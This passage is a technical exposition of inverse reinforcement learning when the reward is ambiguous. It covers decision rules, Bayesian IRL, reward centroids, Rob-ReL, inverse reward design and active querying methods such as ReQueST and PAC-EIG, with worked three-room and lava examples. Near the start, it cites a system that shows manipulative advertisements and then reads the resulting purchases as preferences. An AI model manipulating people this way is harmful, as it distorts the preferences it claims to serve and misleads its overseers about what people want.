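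The learner can also change the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. To correct this, it would need to know what the same people would choose without the advertisements.

A misleading demonstrator acts so that the learner infers the wrong reward. Standard methods have inferred wrong rewards from such demonstrations. These methods assume that the demonstrator's actions depend only on what the demonstrator wants from the task, but a misleading demonstrator's actions also depend on what they want the learner to believe. More recordings of the same kind can't correct the error, because someone who consistently pretends to prefer lit roads leaves the same record as someone who does prefer them.

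Better evidence would come from choices the person made before they knew about the learner, or when they had nothing to gain from what it inferred. It also helps to know who benefits if the learner gets the reward wrong. High-stakes choices are more informative because the demonstrator gives up more reward by pretending. Suppose a demonstrator is known to give up at most 2 units of reward to mislead the learner. The learner can then treat them like anyone else whose behaviour is at most 2 units below the best. The true reward stays in the feasible set, along with many others.

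## Choosing a policy while the reward is still ambiguous

A learner often has to act before it can find out which feasible reward is the true one. In the three-room example, the expert's walk to R leaves both the pit and the snack possible. If someone then locks the door to R, the learner still has to choose between staying in M and going to L.

### Three decision rules

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* sorts existing methods by how they make this kind of choice. Write $\rho(r,\pi)=V^*(r)-V^\pi(r)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in the new environment if $r$ is the true reward, and $\mathcal F$ for the feasible set. The rules are:

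$$\begin{aligned}\text{Best case:}\quad&\min_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal F}\ \rho(r,\pi)\\ \text{Worst case:}\quad&\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal F}\ \rho(r,\pi)\\ \text{Average:}\quad&\min_\pi\ \int_{\mathcal F}w(r)\,\rho(r,\pi)\,dr\end{aligned}$$

Under the best-case rule, the learner picks any feasible reward and plans as if it were true, as maximum-entropy methods do. Under the worst-case rule, it picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under the average rule, it gives each reward a weight $w(r)$, usually its probability, and minimises the weighted average regret.

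Suppose the pit and snack rewards are the only two candidates and the door to R is locked.

| Choice in M | Regret if L holds the pit | Regret if L holds the snack |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 8.1 |
| Go to L | 90 | 0 |

The best-case rule allows either choice, so the outcome depends on which reward the algorithm finds. The worst-case rule selects staying, which has a maximum regret of 8.1. A learner that may choose at random can reduce this slightly by going to L about 8% of the time, which gives an expected regret of 7.4 whichever reward is true.

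Under the average rule, the learner goes to L if the probability of a pit is below 8.3%. At 5%, for example, going to L has an average regret of 4.5, compared with 7.7 for staying. The average and worst-case rules therefore disagree most when a disaster is possible but unlikely.

Both rules also need limits on the rewards. Without them, in some environments every policy has unlimited worst-case regret, so the worst-case rule can't choose between policies, and a uniform average over an unbounded set doesn't exist. The limits can determine the decision. If L can be worth anything from −10 to 1, with equal weight on every value, its average worth is −4.5 and an agent following the average rule stays in M. If the range is −0.5 to 1, the average is 0.25 and the agent goes to L. We can't tell from the expert's walk which range to use.

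### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. It starts with a prior $P(r)$ over rewards and updates it using the demonstrations $D$. With a Boltzmann-rational expert, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

$$P(r\mid D)\ \propto\ P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_r(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_r(s,a')\big)},$$

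where $Q^*_r$ is the optimal Q-value under reward $r$. There are usually too many rewards to score them all, so algorithms take a random walk through the possible rewards that spends more time on the likelier ones. The rewards along the walk then serve as a sample from the posterior.

For a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta=1$, the probability of walking from M to R is 71% if L holds the pit and 55% if it holds the snack, because the snack would sometimes tempt the expert to the left. Each walk to the right therefore makes the pit about 1.29 times as likely relative to the snack. If the pit's initial probability is 5%, three recorded walks raise it to 10%. This is above the 8.3% threshold, so staying in M is now best under the average rule. If the expert were exactly optimal, the walks would leave the probability at 5%.

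The average rule is easier to compute than it looks. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so

$$\int w(r)\big[V^*(r)-V^\pi(r)\big]dr=\text{constant}-V^\pi(\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\int w(r)\,r\,dr.$$

Because the constant doesn't depend on the policy, minimising average regret is the same as planning for the average reward $\bar r$. Once the learner has this average, it can use an ordinary planner. But averaging discards the uncertainty, so the planner treats a room that is certainly worth 0 the same as one that is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100.

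### A neutral prior that isn't neutral

Ramachandran and Amir proposed a uniform prior over a cube, in which every entry of the reward table is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. *Generalizing Behavior* shows that this prior makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data, even though it seems neutral.

In the counterexample, the agent starts in a room with two buttons. One keeps it there and the other sends it to a second room, where both of the two buttons keep it in that room. With a discount factor close to 1, only the long-run reward matters, so an expert should stay in the first room only if its "stay" button is worth more than either button in the second room. Since the prior draws these three values independently from the same range, this happens one time in three. There are four deterministic policies, so an unbiased prior would give each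 a probability of 1/4. Instead, this prior gives each policy that stays 1/6 and each policy that leaves 1/3.

It is debatable whether this counts as a bias. A room with two chances of containing something good may be a better choice, and an expert with random tastes would go there more often. The paper addresses learners that have no such knowledge and aim to treat every policy alike.

To do so, it replaces the limits on the rewards with limits on the values and on the penalties for actions the expert avoids. These values and penalties are the free numbers in the earlier recipe for building feasible rewards, and they can vary in the same way whichever policy the expert follows. This makes every deterministic policy equally probable. Under the two noisy models of the expert, all policies that give each action at least some minimum probability are equally probable. The average reward of the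 resulting feasible set, its *centroid*, has a simple formula.

| Model of the expert | Centroid, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for other actions in states the expert visited |
| Soft-optimal | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)$ |

The soft-optimal centroid is the cloning reward from the section on shaping. This reward can fail in new environments, but the paper offers a new justification for it, that it minimises average regret for a learner with no other information. A more pessimistic reading is that a learner that treats every policy alike has no basis for inferring that the expert had a goal, so it can do little except repeat the expert's actions.

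In the locked building, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for trying to move right from M. The agent therefore stays in M, pushing at the locked door forever, and avoids the pit only by accident.

The paper's simulations show the same pattern. The expert moved around a 10-by-10 grid. The researchers then reversed the arrow buttons, so that pressing "left" moved the agent right, and in some tests they also closed off some cells. Policies planned with the centroid closely resembled a policy designed to match how often the expert took each action in each state. If the expert had been pressing "right" to reach food, the centroid would still reward the agent for pressing "right", which now moved it away from the food. The simulations show how the policies behave but don't measure regret under a true reward, so they aren't evidence that the centroid transfers well.

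Estimating the centroid at least does not take many recordings. If the expert is exactly optimal, the recordings only need to include every state that the expert visits. With 20 such states, each appearing in at least a tenth of the recordings, about 60 recordings are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95% probability.

### Worst-case comparison of two policies

Lazzati and Metelli implemented the worst-case approach in an algorithm called Rob-ReL. It estimates how much better one given policy is than another under the unknown reward, which is a narrower problem than deciding what to do in a new environment. It can combine demonstrations by imperfect experts, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between policies. Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards.

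Rob-ReL then searches the remaining rewards for the largest difference $M$ and the smallest difference $m$ between the values of the two policies. Its estimate is the midpoint, and the worst possible error is half the range:

$$\hat x=\frac{M+m}{2},\qquad \text{error}\le\frac{M-m}{2}.$$

If L can be worth anything from −10 to 1, going there ranges from 90 worse to 9 better than staying in M. The midpoint of that range is −40.5, and the true difference can be up to 49.5 away from it. Because the midpoint is negative, staying has the smaller worst-case regret.

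In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person, Alice, assigned values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The learner had to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. Rewards consistent with the feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimated the midpoint, 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. Using an arbitrary consistent reward could have produced an error as large as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

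With finite data, Rob-ReL comes within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of this worst-case guarantee with high probability. The data it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomially with the size of the task. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback with some slack.

Comparing only two fixed policies keeps the computation manageable, because the difference between them is linear in the reward and finding its extremes is a convex problem. Finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies means maximising a convex function, which is generally hard. Rob-ReL doesn't search for a policy, but a designer with a handful of candidates could compare them in pairs.

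### Treating a written reward as evidence

Ambiguity also affects rewards that people write by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about, and drives through it because the reward doesn't penalise it.

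*Inverse reward design* treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants in the environments she had in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w$ a candidate for her true weights and $\tilde\phi$ the features the robot collects on average when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. Then

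$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The term $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. It stops a candidate from getting credit just for making every possible behaviour look good.

The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight for lava drops out of both the exponential and $Z(w)$, so its distribution stays the same as in the prior. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass but remains as uncertain about lava as before. If it took her reward literally, it would conclude that she was indifferent to lava.

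Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a sample of possible rewards. The second plans with Alice's reward on the training map, treats the result as $\beta$ expert demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. This second method gets roughly as much information from a written reward as it would from recordings of the behaviour that reward produces in training, with the same gaps.

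### Planning to avoid the worst

Planning for the average reward would discard the uncertainty about lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used *risk-averse planning*. The robot draws a sample of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and selects the trajectory $\xi$ that scores best under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\xi\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(\xi).$$

A stricter version uses the worst sampled reward separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of swamp. One sampled reward gives lava −10 and swamp 0, and another gives lava 0 and swamp −10. The path scores −10 when the robot uses a single reward for the whole path, but −20 when it uses the worst reward for each cell. The stricter version worked better in the tests, probably because a small sample may not contain a single reward that penalises every dangerous terrain.

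Risk-averse planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst case. If the designer sets all of one action's features to zero, that action always scores 0, and the robot takes it unless the alternative scores higher under every sampled reward. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features from training worked best.

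The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When the cautious robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that followed the written reward literally did not. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but different readings for lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

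In a harder test, the cautious robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still largely avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Both it and the literal robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the cautious robot's difficulty to the inference, which had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels and also work out how uncertain that sum was. Finding a matching sum is much easier when the written reward is itself a weighted sum of those numbers.

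### Does caution block useful novelty?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, partly because of the rule they chose. Suppose L is worth somewhere between −0.01 and 1, and M is worth 0. The rule that maximises worst-case *reward* stays in M, because going to L might lose a total of 0.09. The rule that minimises worst-case *regret* counts missed opportunities as losses, so it favours going to L, because staying might give up a total of 9.

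Even with regret, caution makes sense only if there is a safe alternative. Staying in M is safe in the three-room example, but stopping a car on a motorway because the road surface looks unfamiliar could be the most dangerous option. In a city, nearly every street has some combination of features the car has never seen, so a car that avoided all such streets could hardly go anywhere.

A robot can be cautious only about differences it can detect. If lava and dirt produce the same features, it has no reason to avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour. No weighted sum of these values is likely to represent what Alice wants.

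### Asking about cases where the candidates disagree

When a person is available, the learner can look for a situation where reward functions that fit the data disagree, and ask the person about it. In the locked building, if the pit has a probability of 5%, the learner's best choice is to go to L, with an average regret of 4.5. Asking what L contains would reduce this regret to zero, so the learner benefits from asking if doing so lowers its reward by less than 4.5.

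*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it so that it hits one. Under one candidate reward, the driver should minimise the number of people harmed, and under another, the driver should never divert the train towards anyone. These rewards lead to different choices only when there are people on both tracks and more on the current one. That almost never happens in ordinary data, so the learner has to generate such a case and ask for feedback on it.

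Their method, ReQueST, first records random behaviour and trains a model that can generate realistic trajectories. It then designs trajectories for the user to judge, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn the reward from these labels, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied. ReQueST designs four kinds of trajectory:

- ones on which the networks disagree most
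- ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour the networks overrate
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the networks consider unsafe
- ones as different as possible from those the user has already labelled

The high-reward trajectories could have exposed the feeding robot's mistake before anyone trained a robot to make it.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, the agent started near its goal in training but had to get past a trap in the test. ReQueST's reward labelled every unsafe state as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to user feedback on trajectories from the training environment identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better at a car-racing game and at recognising handwritten digits that were missing from the training environment.

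Much of the advantage came from questions about situations the agent hadn't reached. A simpler method, which used questions about random trajectories from the same generative model, also learned the navigation and digit tasks, but more slowly. In the racing game, though, choosing the questions instead of drawing them at random produced a clearly better driver.

The generative model is also a limitation, because ReQueST can query users only about situations the model can produce. For the digit task, Reddy and colleagues trained the model on images of all ten digits, including the five that the learner would later have to recognise. A model trained only on an empty test track would be unlikely to generate pedestrians. Very unusual queries can also be hard to answer. Unrealistic trajectories were essential in the navigation task, but realistic ones worked best in the racing game, where odd images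 would be difficult to judge.

### Questions with a guarantee

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) combines Bayesian inference with a rule for when the learner should stop requesting demonstrations. The learner picks a starting state, and a Boltzmann-rational expert demonstrates from there. The aim is a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that its regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

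The PAC-EIG method tracks possible mistakes in the learner's current policy. For every state and alternative action, it distinguishes three possibilities: the alternative is no better, slightly better, or better by at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. If the policy loses less than this amount at every step, its total discounted loss is less than $\varepsilon$. PAC-EIG then chooses the starting state from which a demonstration should reveal the most about these mistakes.

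An earlier method started demonstrations in the states where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show how this can fail in a grid with a jail cell that the agent can never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random there and stays just as unpredictable after any number of demonstrations. The earlier method chose the jail every time, which gave it no useful information. PAC-EIG, and a variant that selects for as much information as possible about the reward, found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

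In a 10-by-10 grid with random rewards and two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gave more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret by the 50th question. Each answer was a single action. The unweighted version did no better than an older method based on the risk of large regret, so most of the improvement came from the weighting. In an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the older method roughly matched both new ones.

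Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions, but it is very loose. For a grid with 100 states and four actions, with $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=4$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, their formula gives about 1.5 trillion questions. The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and how often the expert makes mistakes.

More importantly for transfer, the guarantee covers only the environment where the learner asks its questions. In the three rooms, with the door to R open, walking right is optimal under both the pit and the snack rewards. Asking about L would therefore be of no use to PAC-EIG, and the learner would be unprepared if someone locked the door. The question would be useful to the variant that tries to learn the reward, because an expert who starts in L leaves almost immediately if it holds a pit but stays put half the time if it holds a snack.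 If the environment may change, some questions are worth asking even when their answers don't affect which policy is best in the current one.

### When no candidate is right

All these methods assume that the true reward is among the candidates. If it isn't, the learner may be wrong without being uncertain. Suppose some candidates reward paving and others reward lighting, but the driver's real concern is flooding. Every candidate gives a high reward to a paved, lit road along a river, so the worst-case rule treats the road as safe, and a learner that asks only when the candidates differ won't ask the driver about it.

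More data can make a Bayesian learner confident in the wrong reward. Suppose a driver values paving at 0.4 and takes the paved road 60% of the time, but the learner considers only the values 0 and 1, which predict 50% and 73%. After 500 choices, 300 of them for the paved road, the odds are more than 20,000 to one for 0 over 1, so the learner is almost certain that the driver doesn't care about paving.

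Comparing the best candidate's predictions with the recordings would reveal this mistake. If the driver had no preference, 300 or more paved choices out of 500 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected 250. This check can show that the whole list of candidates is too narrow, which comparing the candidates with one another can't do. The feasible set used by Rob-ReL can give a similar warning, because the set is empty if the feedback contradicts the assumptions so badly that no reward satisfies all of it.

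Neither check helps with something that never appears in the recordings, such as flooding if they were all made during a dry summer. For that, the learner needs questions that don't depend on its candidates disagreeing. ReQueST's high-reward and unfamiliar trajectories help, because a user can label a trajectory unsafe even if every network rates it as good. People can also answer open questions, such as what else they would want to know about a road before driving on it. If the answer is "whether it floods", the designer has to add that feature before any of the three decision rules can use it.
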